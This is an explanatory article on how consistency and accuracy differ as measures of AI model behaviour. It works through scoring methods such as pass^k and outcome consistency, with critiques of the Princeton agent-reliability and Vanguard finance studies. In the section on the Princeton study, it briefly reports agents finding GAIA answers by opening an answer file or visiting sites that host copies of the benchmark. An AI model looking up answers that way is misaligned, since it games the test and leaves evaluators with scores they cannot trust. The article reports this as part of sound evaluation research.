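# Consistency versus accuracy as criteria for evaluating AI model behaviour

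## What accuracy and consistency each measure

Evaluations of AI models mostly report accuracy, the share of questions or tasks that a system gets right. A growing number also report consistency, which is how far a system's answers agree when someone repeats a question, rewords it, or asks a related one. The two measures can differ whenever a system makes mistakes, but they are easy to confuse because a system that is always right also always agrees with itself.

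Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of an airline's customer-service agent, a language model that can look up bookings and act on them. A customer asks, "Can I get a refund for order #12345?" Over five runs of the identical request, the agent approves the refund three times and denies it twice. These answers show that the agent is inconsistent, but measuring its accuracy also requires knowing the airline's policy. The agent is 60% accurate if the policy allows the refund and 40% accurate if it doesn't. An agent that denied the refund all five times would be perfectly consistent, and either always right or always wrong, depending on the policy.

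Accuracy is the share of answers or task attempts that are correct by an outside standard. On a benchmark, that standard is the answer key, so mistakes in the key can make the accuracy score wrong. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because other researchers had found errors in them. Evaluators can compute consistency from the answers alone, without a key, which is a large part of its appeal.

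### Three kinds of consistency

Researchers don't agree on what "consistency" covers. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson et al., 2025) surveys work from 2019 to 2025 and finds many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. Three kinds of consistency matter most for evaluation.

Run-to-run consistency is the extent to which repeated attempts at the same task give the same result. Attempts differ because language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Novikova and colleagues point out that high temperatures can overstate inconsistency by forcing a model into words it would normally avoid. Measured consistency also depends on what has to match. A customer requesting a refund cares only about the decision, but the strictest measure in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*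 (2026) compares the agent's complete record of plans and actions, so one different word in a plan counts as a mismatch even if every action was the same.

Rewording consistency is how far a system's answers stay the same when a question changes but its meaning doesn't. An AI travel agent that can book a flight "departing Friday morning" but picks the wrong date for "Friday AM" lacks it. Testers can also shuffle the options of a multiple-choice question, relabel A, B and C as X, Y and Z, translate the question or add an irrelevant sentence. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) used all of these in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They also used negation, which reverses the question and so changes the right answer, meaning that a system fails if it keeps its old answer.

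Negation belongs under logical consistency, which is whether answers to related questions can all be true together. A model that accepts a statement should reject its opposite, and a model that accepts that X implies Y and that Y implies Z should accept that X implies Z. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) cites a well-known failure in which various GPT models could not infer "B is A" from "A is B". A newer test, in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), has a model use a concept in one prompt and judge the result in another, then counts how often the two agree. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) uses "factual consistency" to mean agreement with the facts in a knowledge base, which is accuracy rather than logical consistency.

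A system can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the airline refunds orders up to 30 days old.

- One agent takes the limit to be 60 days. It approves a 45-day-old order in every run and every wording, refuses a 70-day-old one, and confirms when asked that 45 days is inside the limit. It is consistent in all three senses, and wrong about every order between 31 and 60 days old.
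- Another agent settles on 30 or 60 days at random when a conversation starts and keeps to it. Each conversation is logically consistent, and the conversations contradict one another.
- A third agent states in every run that the limit is 30 days, then approves the 45-day-old order anyway. Repeating or rewording the questions shows nothing amiss. Putting the two answers side by side does.

*Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers* reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, answered a question about epinephrine flush volume wrongly in all three English runs and correctly in all three Chinese runs. This is only one question, but a tester who repeated only the English version would have found the answers perfectly consistent even though they were wrong.

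Conversely, an agent can be stable across wordings but not across runs if its success rate stays the same however a request is phrased. An agent that gets refunds right 60% of the time, whatever the customer's wording, will get full marks on any score that compares accuracy on paraphrases with accuracy on the originals. Rabanser and colleagues use a score of this type.

Accuracy and consistency are not fully independent. If each question has one right answer, a system that is always right is also consistent in all three senses, so one could argue that enough accuracy makes consistency redundant. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect systems but reply that frontier models are still far from perfect on realistic agent tasks.

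### The four combinations

An agent's decisions can be right or wrong, and consistent or inconsistent, which gives four combinations. Suppose order #12345 qualifies for a refund, and an observer who doesn't know the policy sees only the agent's five decisions.

| Approvals and denials in five runs | Combination | What the observer can notice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | Consistent and right | Full agreement |
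| 4 and 1 | Inconsistent and mostly right | Disagreement |
| 1 and 4 | Inconsistent and mostly wrong | Disagreement |
| 0 and 5 | Consistent and wrong | Full agreement |

A split decision shows that at least one run went wrong, but not which one. When all five runs agree, five approvals look as trustworthy as five denials. Zhang and colleagues, who present the same four combinations of accuracy and consistency as quadrants, call inconsistent wrong answers detectable and consistent wrong answers undetectable by any signal based on agreement alone. Most of the errors on their finance questions were of the undetectable kind. The word "detectable" is slightly too strong, because a filter that flags disagreement also flags right answers. About two thirds of the inconsistent answers in their data were right, so somebody still has to check the flagged answers.

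Checking a model's consistency across languages sometimes reveals a problem that checking within one language misses. DeepSeek's three English answers agreed with each other, but asking the question in Chinese revealed a problem.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have long called a test reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it claims to measure. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) lists the usual forms of reliability: the same person scores alike on two occasions, two examiners score alike, and the items within one test give results that agree. Run-to-run consistency is close to the first of these. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives examples of validity problems in AI, such as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, that might really be measuring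 politeness. Such a test would be invalid even if it returned the same score every week.

Reliability puts a ceiling on validity, and the textbook model shows why. Write an observed score X as a stable part T plus noise that is unrelated to anything else. Reliability r is the share of the score's variance that comes from the stable part, Var(T)/Var(X). The correlation between X and some outside criterion Y then works out as

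corr(X, Y) = √r × corr(T, Y),

and since corr(T, Y) is at most 1, the whole can't exceed √r. A test with a reliability of 0.49 can't correlate above 0.7 with anything, however clever its design. Raising r to 1 removes the ceiling and does nothing else: corr(T, Y) may still be zero, because the stable part need not be what the tester set out to measure. The refund agent has a ceiling of the same sort. With three approvals and two denials, it cannot be more than 60% accurate on that order.

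In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) showed four commercial chatbots charts of a letter E turned left, right, up or down, and asked which way each letter pointed. On four of the charts all 61 letters pointed the same way, so a consistent model should report one direction for the whole chart, whether or not it's the correct one. Gemini, in its default Fast mode, did so in 96% of trials and would have passed a screen for consistency. But its overall accuracy was 43.0%, the lowest in the study, and it scored 11.0%, 0.0% and 1.4% on the charts pointing left, up and down.

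That is a lenient test of consistency. The model sees all 61 letters in one picture and gives all its answers in one reply, so it can pass by choosing a direction once. GROK's Fast mode passed in 98% of trials, but it gave the same direction under two versions of the prompt on only 42% of charts. The two versions differed in more than wording, since one included a rule for reading the letters. But even when two people ran the same chart with the same prompt, the model gave them the same direction only half the time.

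Some questions have no answer key, so a tester can check little besides whether a model's answers are logically consistent. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) studies this case using methods from stated-preference economics, the field that surveys people on what they would pay for things. It treats coherent answers as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model's judgement, which seems right because the agent with the imaginary 60-day limit was also coherent.

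AI researchers use "reliability" in several senses beyond its meaning in testing, so it helps to check which one a paper uses. In *Beyond accuracy*, it means repeatability. Several models that were flawless on one run of a medical assessment task failed outright on another. Forecasters use it for calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right, which is why plots of the two are called reliability diagrams. Rabanser and colleagues use it for a set of engineering properties: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and limited harm from failures. They set aside the classical engineering definition, the probability of running without failure for a given period under given conditions, because nobody has yet settled what counts as a failure for AI agents or which tasks to expect.

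"Reliability" has other meanings too. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), it refers to the error rate. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) uses it to mean near-perfect success on simple tasks, similar to the 99.999% uptime that some web services promise. A headline that calls a new model "less reliable" could therefore mean that it makes more errors, behaves less consistently, or misjudges its own chances of success.

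### Systematic and random error

Errors that recur in the same direction are systematic, and statisticians call their average size bias. Errors that vary from one attempt to the next are random, and variance measures their spread. For numerical estimates the two add up exactly. If θ is the true value, X the estimate and μ the average estimate over many attempts, then X − θ splits into (μ − θ) + (X − μ). Square this and take the average, and the cross term vanishes, because X − μ averages to zero. What remains is

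mean squared error = (μ − θ)² + average of (X − μ)² = bias² + variance.

Suppose one thermometer always reads 3 degrees high, so its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 9. Another is right on average, but its readings have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, so its bias is 0 and its mean squared error is 25. For a single reading, the first thermometer is better, even though it is never right. The second would be better if its standard deviation were less than 3 degrees.

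Which thermometer is better depends on the use. Averaging n independent readings divides the variance by n, so three readings lower the second thermometer's mean squared error to 25/3, or about 8.3. The first thermometer's stays at 9 even after a thousand readings. However, the first measures exactly how much the temperature has risen since morning, because its constant error cancels in the subtraction. Someone who checks it once against a known temperature can also subtract 3 degrees from every later reading and get exact values. That check requires an outside standard, the equivalent of an answer key, and without one the owner has no reason to suspect that the readings are wrong.

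The chatbots' mistakes on the eye charts were mostly systematic. Random misreadings would have spread roughly evenly over the wrong directions, but Wasif and colleagues found that a single direction accounted for 53% to 80% of each system's errors. When Claude's Fast mode erred, it usually read up as down. The comparison with thermometers is imperfect here, because this bias can't simply be subtracted. Claude also answered "down" when the chart did point down, so someone who sees only that answer can't tell which way the chart pointed.

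When answers are simply right or wrong, error is also not a simple sum of bias and variance. If a system gets a question right in one run out of five and its most common answer is wrong, making it always give that answer may remove the variation but will lower its accuracy on that question from 20% to zero.

### Consistency and predictability

A system is consistent if it behaves the same way each time it attempts the same task, and predictable if people can tell in advance which tasks it will fail. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) compare two self-driving systems in *PredictaBoard*. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other does better overall, but its failures follow no pattern. They judge the first safer because a human can take over at dusk.

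A model that always repeats its answers can still make errors that users can't foresee. It might give the same answer to a sum every time and add 50-digit numbers correctly, yet always get 3913 + 92 wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem. In it, the AI has the correct answers at scattered points and fills in between them by a fixed rule, so the same question always gets the same answer. Its error is small near a known point and large in the middle of a gap, and users can't see where the gaps are.

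They also land in the big gaps more often than the average gap size would suggest. Gans describes a bridge of alternating 2-metre and 8-metre spans, whose long spans are the dangerous ones. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the span they are on at any point averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. This is theory, not a measurement of any real system.

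*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five types of task, with 15 phrasings each. Larger and more heavily trained models gave steadier results across phrasings, but they did not develop a range of easy tasks on which users could count on them. Consistency across phrasings can therefore improve without this kind of predictability improving. None of the models is more recent than 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how well today's systems do on such tasks.

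People don't reliably guess where a model will succeed or fail. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people seeing a model succeed or fail on one question and judging how it would do on another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people misjudged which questions those models could answer. A consistent failure is easier to work around than a random one, because someone who has found it can expect it to recur and send that task elsewhere.

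## Scoring repeated runs of the same task

Evaluators who run each task several times need to turn a record such as "three successes, two failures" into a score. Existing scoring methods can rank the same agents in opposite orders. The scores also reflect variation unrelated to the agent's judgement, some of it from the computers that run the model.

### Why identical requests get different results

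Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, the model computes a score for every candidate, and the software running it turns the scores into probabilities and draws one candidate at random. If candidate i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

If the top candidate scores 1 point more than the runner-up, it is 2.7 times as likely to be picked at a temperature of 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely at 0.1. At temperature zero the software always picks the top candidate, so the same request should always get the same answer.

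A model given the same prompt repeatedly at temperature zero often doesn't produce the same text each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports 1,000 runs of Qwen3-235B at temperature zero with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other eight said "New York City". Both are true, so a tester who checked only the facts would have found no inconsistency at that point.

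Repeated runs start to differ because of rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives exactly the same result every time, so Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the order varies because the chip's cores work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times.

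A model's answer to the same prompt can change with the number of other people using the server. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently for large and small batches. This produces tiny rounding differences, which can change which of two almost tied candidate tokens comes first. Everything the model writes afterwards then continues from a different word. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user can't control what other people ask.

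When He and colleagues rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on this work in SGLang, another program for running language models. It also names batch size as the largest source of variation, but it takes that diagnosis from the earlier post, so it isn't independent confirmation.

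Agents have further sources of variation because they act on things that change. Web pages and search results differ from one day to the next. In τ-bench, the simulated customer follows a prompt but may word its replies differently in each run. A score based on repeated runs combines the variation from all these sources.

### pass@k, pass^k and outcome consistency

The simplest scores extend accuracy to several attempts. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Rabanser and colleagues credit pass^k to Yao and colleagues, who introduced τ-bench in 2024. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then

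pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

The benchmark score for each metric is its average over all tasks. When k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal accuracy. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the agent can ever solve, and pass^k approaches the share that it never fails.

pass@k suits work where somebody can check the attempts and keep a good one, such as a programmer who runs each version of a program against a set of tests. It is a poor guide to the refund agent, whose customers each get one attempt and can't choose the best of five. For them pass^k is more informative.

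Suppose the refund agent was right in three of its five runs. Five runs contain ten possible pairs, and both runs succeeded in three of those pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.6 gives 0.36, which is too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the square by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

Outcome consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues propose, measures how much an agent's results vary, whether or not they are good. The variance of a pass/fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives

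1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

This quantity is 1 for a task that the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 for a task it passes half the time. The score is the average of this quantity over tasks.

Consider three agents on a benchmark of ten tasks:

| Agent | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always solves the same six tasks and always fails the other four | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
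| B solves every task 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| C always fails | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A and B have the same accuracy, and an evaluator who ran each task once would probably see little difference between them. B scores higher on pass@5 because it solves almost every task at least once in five tries, while A scores higher on pass^5. On outcome consistency, C ties with A and scores far above B, even though B solves six tasks in an average run and C solves none.

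The same problem affects agents that are weak but not as useless as C. If an agent improves from solving a task 10% of the time to solving it 50% of the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 0.64 to 0, even though its pass^5 rises from almost 0 to 0.03. A developer who optimised only for outcome consistency would therefore have a reason not to improve an agent's performance on hard tasks.

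The formula for outcome consistency is also narrower than its name suggests, because it uses only whether each run succeeded or failed. If the right answer is 1917 and an agent answers 1912, 1915, 1920, 1921 and 1934, it has failed every time, so it gets a perfect consistency score. Yet Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where Rabanser and colleagues publish their results, describes outcome consistency as whether an agent returns the same final response every time. Outcome consistency also requires an answer key, unlike scores that compare the answers with one another.

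### How accuracy and the number of runs affect the score

Write pₜ for the success rate on task t and a for the average success rate, which is the agent's accuracy. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. Applied to 2pₜ − 1, this gives

outcome consistency = (2a − 1)² + 4 × Var(pₜ),

where Var(pₜ) is the variance of the success rate across tasks. A variance can't be negative, so outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)². At 60% accuracy this floor is 0.04, which is exactly B's score because B does equally well on every task. At 90% accuracy the floor is 0.64, and at 99% it is 0.96. An agent that is right only 10% of the time also can't score below 0.64.

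Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. For outcome consistency, this description is fair when an agent solves about half its tasks. It becomes less so as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%, because the lowest possible consistency score then leaves little room for variation.

One way to adjust for this is to calculate how far an agent has got from its floor towards 1:

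(score − floor) ÷ (1 − floor) = Var(pₜ) ÷ a(1 − a).

The right-hand side is the share of the variation in pass/fail results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs. Psychologists call this a reliability coefficient. A gets 1 and B gets 0. C gets no value because the formula divides zero by zero, which seems right because C has no successes to repeat.

The number of runs matters too. With five runs, a task can only score 1 (all five results agree), 0.36 (a 4–1 split) or 0.04 (a 3–2 split). Suppose an agent passes or fails on the flip of a fair coin, so that its true score is 0. Five flips agree with probability 1/16, split 4–1 with probability 5/16, and split 3–2 with probability 10/16. The average score is therefore

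1 × 1/16 + 0.36 × 5/16 + 0.04 × 10/16 = 0.2.

With K runs, the expected score exceeds the true score by (1 − true score)/K. In a five-run test, B would average about 0.23 instead of its true score of 0.04. Ten runs would halve this excess, and evaluators can also remove it, on average, by converting a five-run score to (5 × score − 1)/4, which turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.84 into 0.80.

An early version of the Princeton study made a related error in measuring consistency. According to Princeton, the preprint used the small-sample variance estimate, which multiplies the observed variance by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. It then divided the result by the largest variance possible at the task's own success rate. For pass/fail data, the observed variance always equals that maximum, so with five runs the ratio was 5/4 for every task with mixed results. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gave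 a negative number, which the code replaced with 0. A 4–1 split therefore scored the same as a 3–2 split, and the reported "consistency" was the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same result.

Four readers noticed the mistake. The final version, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, uses the observed variance and divides it by 0.25 for every task. The divisor had to change because the old one would still have given every mixed task a score of exactly 0. Older figures still circulate. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the preprint, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which isn't comparable with the current results.

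### An agent that stores its first answer

A developer can make an agent perfectly consistent from run to run, without making it any better, by having it save its first answer to each request and return that answer whenever it receives the identical request again.

Suppose agent B does this. It still has a 60% chance of answering each task correctly on the first attempt, so its expected accuracy stays at 60%, but its outcome consistency rises from 0.04 to 1. The five attempts at a task now either all succeed or all fail, so expected pass^5 rises from 0.08 to 0.60 and expected pass@5 falls from 0.99 to 0.60. B's expected scores now match A's on every measure in the table.

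Storing the answers gives customers equal treatment, because two people who send the same request get the same decision. But it also turns random errors into systematic ones. Before, B's errors on a given task varied between runs, so a customer who got a wrong answer could ask again. Now every later request gets the first answer, even if it is wrong. B might get four or eight tasks right in a given set of ten, and further runs will never bring it back to six.

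pass^k is therefore not immune to this trick, though it does limit the reward. Storing answers can't raise pass^k above the agent's accuracy, whereas outcome consistency goes to 1 however bad the answers are. A tester could expose the simplest version by changing a word in the request, since the agent would have no saved answer for the new wording.

The engineering fix for temperature zero has a similar effect without deliberately storing answers. Once the 1,000 Feynman texts are identical, any mistake in one appears in all of them. There were good reasons for He and colleagues to want this, including reproducible experiments and more stable training. But their result only measures repeatability, because they counted distinct texts rather than correct ones.

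### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and running code. They also used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed a check for errors. A GAIA answer has to match the reference answer, apart from small differences in formatting. A τ-bench task counts as a success only if the airline's database ends up in the right state.

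Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but models that reason at length before answering don't offer this setting, so those ran on their default settings. Comparisons between the two groups therefore mix differences in the models with differences in sampling. The researchers warn that temperature zero may overstate consistency, because an agent might need a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy.

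Several ways for agents to find the GAIA answers were closed before the final version. Agents could open a folder that held a file containing the answer, and some went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. Looking up answers raises consistency scores as well as accuracy scores, since an agent that does so will be right every time.

In Princeton's tracker, averages over the two benchmarks range from 16.7% to 80.0% for accuracy and from 0.55 to 0.87 for outcome consistency. Agents rank quite differently on the two measures. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, four agents share the top consistency score of 0.84. Three of them solve 68.5%, 73.3% and 79.2% of the questions. The fourth, Claude 3 Haiku, is the oldest model in the study and solves 12.9%, the lowest share of all.

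Much of Claude 3 Haiku's consistency score comes from the minimum set by its low accuracy. An agent with 12.9% accuracy can't score below 0.55, while the minimums for the other three agents are between 0.14 and 0.34. After the adjustment for accuracy, Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.64 and the others score between 0.76 and 0.81. But the minimum doesn't explain the score of every consistent but inaccurate agent. Another agent solves only 25.7% of GAIA and scores 0.82 for consistency before the adjustment and 0.76 after it.

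The table below compares Claude 3 Haiku with two OpenAI models released about four months apart. The τ-bench results come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The floors are calculated using the formula above.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
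| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.35 |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled while outcome consistency barely changed. This is the table's clearest example of the gap the researchers describe. GPT-5.5 can solve many more questions, but on a large share of them it still succeeds in some runs and fails in others.

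Small differences in the τ-bench rows mean little. GPT-5.5 scores 0.03 higher than GPT-5.2, but with 26 tasks, a single task changing from a unanimous result to a 3–2 split moves the score by 0.04. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 also have the same floor on τ-bench, because Claude 3 Haiku's failure rate equals GPT-5.5's success rate.

### The trend over 24 months

The study's main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas an agent on the open web has many more ways to go wrong, though they don't claim to have ruled out other explanations.

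Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score behind this headline. The score averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success, and outcome consistency is a third of the consistency part. If an agent's outcome consistency rose from 0.6 to a perfect 1 and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise by about 0.04. The more specific finding about repeated runs is that outcome consistency is still modest, and the newest models don't reliably improve on it across both benchmarks.

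The remaining consistency measures cover how an agent works and what resources it uses. The researchers compare methods by looking separately at which types of action an agent takes and the order it takes them in. An agent that searches, opens a page and then calculates has used the same actions as one that opens a page, searches and then calculates, but in a different order. All 15 agents score higher on the mix of actions (0.77 to 0.90 in the tracker) than on their order (0.58 to 0.78). Consistency of cost, time and other resources runs from 0.68 to 0.81. Under the study's formula, these quantities typically vary between runs of the same task by roughly 20% to 40% of their average.

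Low scores on these measures don't always indicate a fault. An auditor may care about the order of an agent's steps, but Rabanser and colleagues say that users who value flexibility can leave the action measures out of the score.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can approach a problem in more ways. Low accuracy could also explain part of the pattern, since smaller models tend to be less accurate and an agent that fails nearly every task gets a high consistency score. The researchers make a similar point about GAIA, where some models become more consistent as the questions get harder, probably because they fail them every time. Comparing small and large models of equal accuracy, or adjusting the consistency score for accuracy, would help separate the two explanations.

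### Whether more capable models will be reliable anyway

Rabanser and colleagues give two replies to the objection that enough accuracy makes consistency redundant. The first is that today's models are far from perfect. The second is that researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve, so the best agents will sometimes fail at some realistic tasks for the foreseeable future. As long as that is true, two agents with equal accuracy can differ as much as A and B do, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that A's fixed failures are easier to manage.

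The objection is stronger against outcome consistency than this reply allows. The essay says that the metrics are built so that gains in accuracy don't automatically bring gains in reliability. But an agent that improves from 80% to 95% accuracy raises its lowest possible consistency score from 0.36 to 0.81, whatever its developers do about consistency. At that point a high score shows little beyond the agent's accuracy.

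Rabanser and colleagues also consider how much accuracy would be enough. They think people could not simply tolerate a 1% error rate in agents that act on their own when the stakes are high. They put the necessary accuracy for such agents at 99.9% to 99.999%, and doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it.

pass^k shows why the extra nines matter. Suppose an agent handles 100 customers a day and has the same chance of success with each. At 99% accuracy, it gets through a day without an error 37% of the time. At 99.9% the figure is 90%, and at 99.999% it is 99.9%. Whether one error a day is acceptable depends on what the error costs, so the threshold for a refund agent could reasonably be lower than for an agent that runs an industrial plant.

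The essay also acknowledges that reliability might be improving fast enough, even if more slowly than accuracy. If the preprint's trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. The researchers don't expect this, because they think that going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. This is their judgement, and a test of the present size couldn't settle it, because an agent that failed once in every 1,000 attempts would have a 44% chance of getting through all 825 GAIA attempts without a failure.

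## How often models give the same wrong answer every time

Zhang and colleagues at the investment firm Vanguard found that about 60% of the mistakes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 made on finance questions persisted when the questions were reworded. Studies of other models and tasks give very different figures. The share depends on how good the model is, how long the task takes, and what the researchers count as the same answer.

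### The Vanguard study

The researchers drew 200 random questions from each of four sets. Three sets are multiple-choice. Two of these come from the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) curriculum, at Level 1 and the harder Level 2, and the third comes from Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exams, which cover technical analysis and market structure. The fourth set, FinQA, requires the model to find figures in financial tables and calculate a number.

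They then varied the questions in up to ten ways, including the shuffled options, translations and negations described earlier. For each question and type of change, one model wrote three variants and another checked them. GPT-5.5 or Claude then answered the original and the variants. The study has 23,170 observations, each covering one model's answers to one question under one type of change. Each observation records whether the model was right and how much its answers agreed, scored from 0 to 1.

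| Agreement between answers | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

The 60% figure comes from the "Wrong" column, where 1,213 of the 2,014 errors had a consistency of at least 0.8. (The paper says that an error is 2.03 times as likely to be consistent as inconsistent, but its own counts give 1.5.)

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones. Consistent answers made up 90% of all observations but only 60% of the errors, so consistency is some evidence of correctness. Still, discarding every inconsistent answer would leave most of the errors in place and lower the error rate only from 8.7% to 5.8%.

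### What counts as consistent

Zhang and colleagues also report that in 77.7% of consistent errors the model gave the same wrong answer on every variant, and that the rate of consistent errors barely changes when they require more agreement. Both findings are weaker than they seem because of how the score works on multiple-choice questions.

The score is 1 − H/log n, where n is the number of answers and H is their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. With four answers, only five scores are possible:

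| Pattern of four answers | Score |
|---|---|
| All the same | 1 |
| Three the same, one different | 0.59 |
| Two pairs | 0.5 |
| One pair, two others | 0.25 |
| All different | 0 |

Any threshold from 0.6 to 1 therefore requires all four answers to agree. The definition hardly changes over that range, so the results are nearly the same. A threshold of 0.5 also includes answers that split three to one or two to two, which raises consistent errors from 5.2% of all observations to 7.2%, or from 60% of errors to about 83%.

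The 77.7% figure has a similar explanation. It represents 942 of the 1,213 consistent errors, which is exactly how many came from the three multiple-choice sets. The other 271 came from FinQA. It looks as if every multiple-choice case counted as identical, which the score more or less guarantees, and no FinQA case did. The models may have written the same number in different ways, but that is a guess.

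The four sets differ more than the headline figure suggests:

| Question set | Errors | Consistent errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| CMT | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 83% |

Harder CFA questions produced a larger share of consistent errors. FinQA had the largest share, but this result needs the most caution because a mistake in the answer key looks like a consistent error. If the key is wrong and the model is right, the model will probably give the same right answer on every variant and be marked wrong each time. Zhang and colleagues chose the CFA and CMT questions partly because professionals had validated them as exam items, whereas FinQA questions are not exam items.

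The number of observations also makes the study look larger than it is, because there were only 800 original questions. With ten types of change and six combinations of tested model, writer and checker, one question that models keep getting wrong could appear in the data up to 60 times. The 60% is a share of observations, and the share of distinct questions that a model gets consistently wrong could be higher or lower. The choice of writer and checker made little difference, however. Consistent errors made up 4.2% to 6.3% of observations in each of the six combinations.

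### Errors that two models share

GPT-5.5 and Claude often failed on the same items. Zhang and colleagues compared them on 4,264 items that both had answered. If the models' errors were unrelated, the chance that both were wrong on an item would be the product of their error rates, about 1%, which would be 45 items. But both were wrong on 282 items, and both were consistently wrong on 159.

The paper understates the overlap in errors. It compares the 159 shared consistent errors with the 45 shared errors expected by chance, and concludes that shared errors were 3.5 times as common as expected. But the 45 includes errors of every kind, so it should be compared with all 282 shared errors, which makes the ratio 6.3. Consistent errors alone were about 5% of observations, so chance would produce only about a dozen shared ones.

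A large overlap doesn't prove that the models learned the same false beliefs, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of the questions on a test are hard, and two models with nothing in common each get 90% of the hard ones wrong and everything else right. Each has an error rate of 9%, so multiplying the two rates gives an expected overlap of 0.8% of questions. But both will be wrong on 8.1%, ten times as many. Mistakes in the answer key also add to the overlap, because two models that answer those questions correctly are both marked wrong.

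Two models choosing the same wrong option would be stronger evidence of a common cause. Zhang and colleagues report that on some questions both models gave the same wrong answer every time. But 159 is the number of shared items, and the paper doesn't report how many of them had matching wrong answers.

### Small models on medical questions

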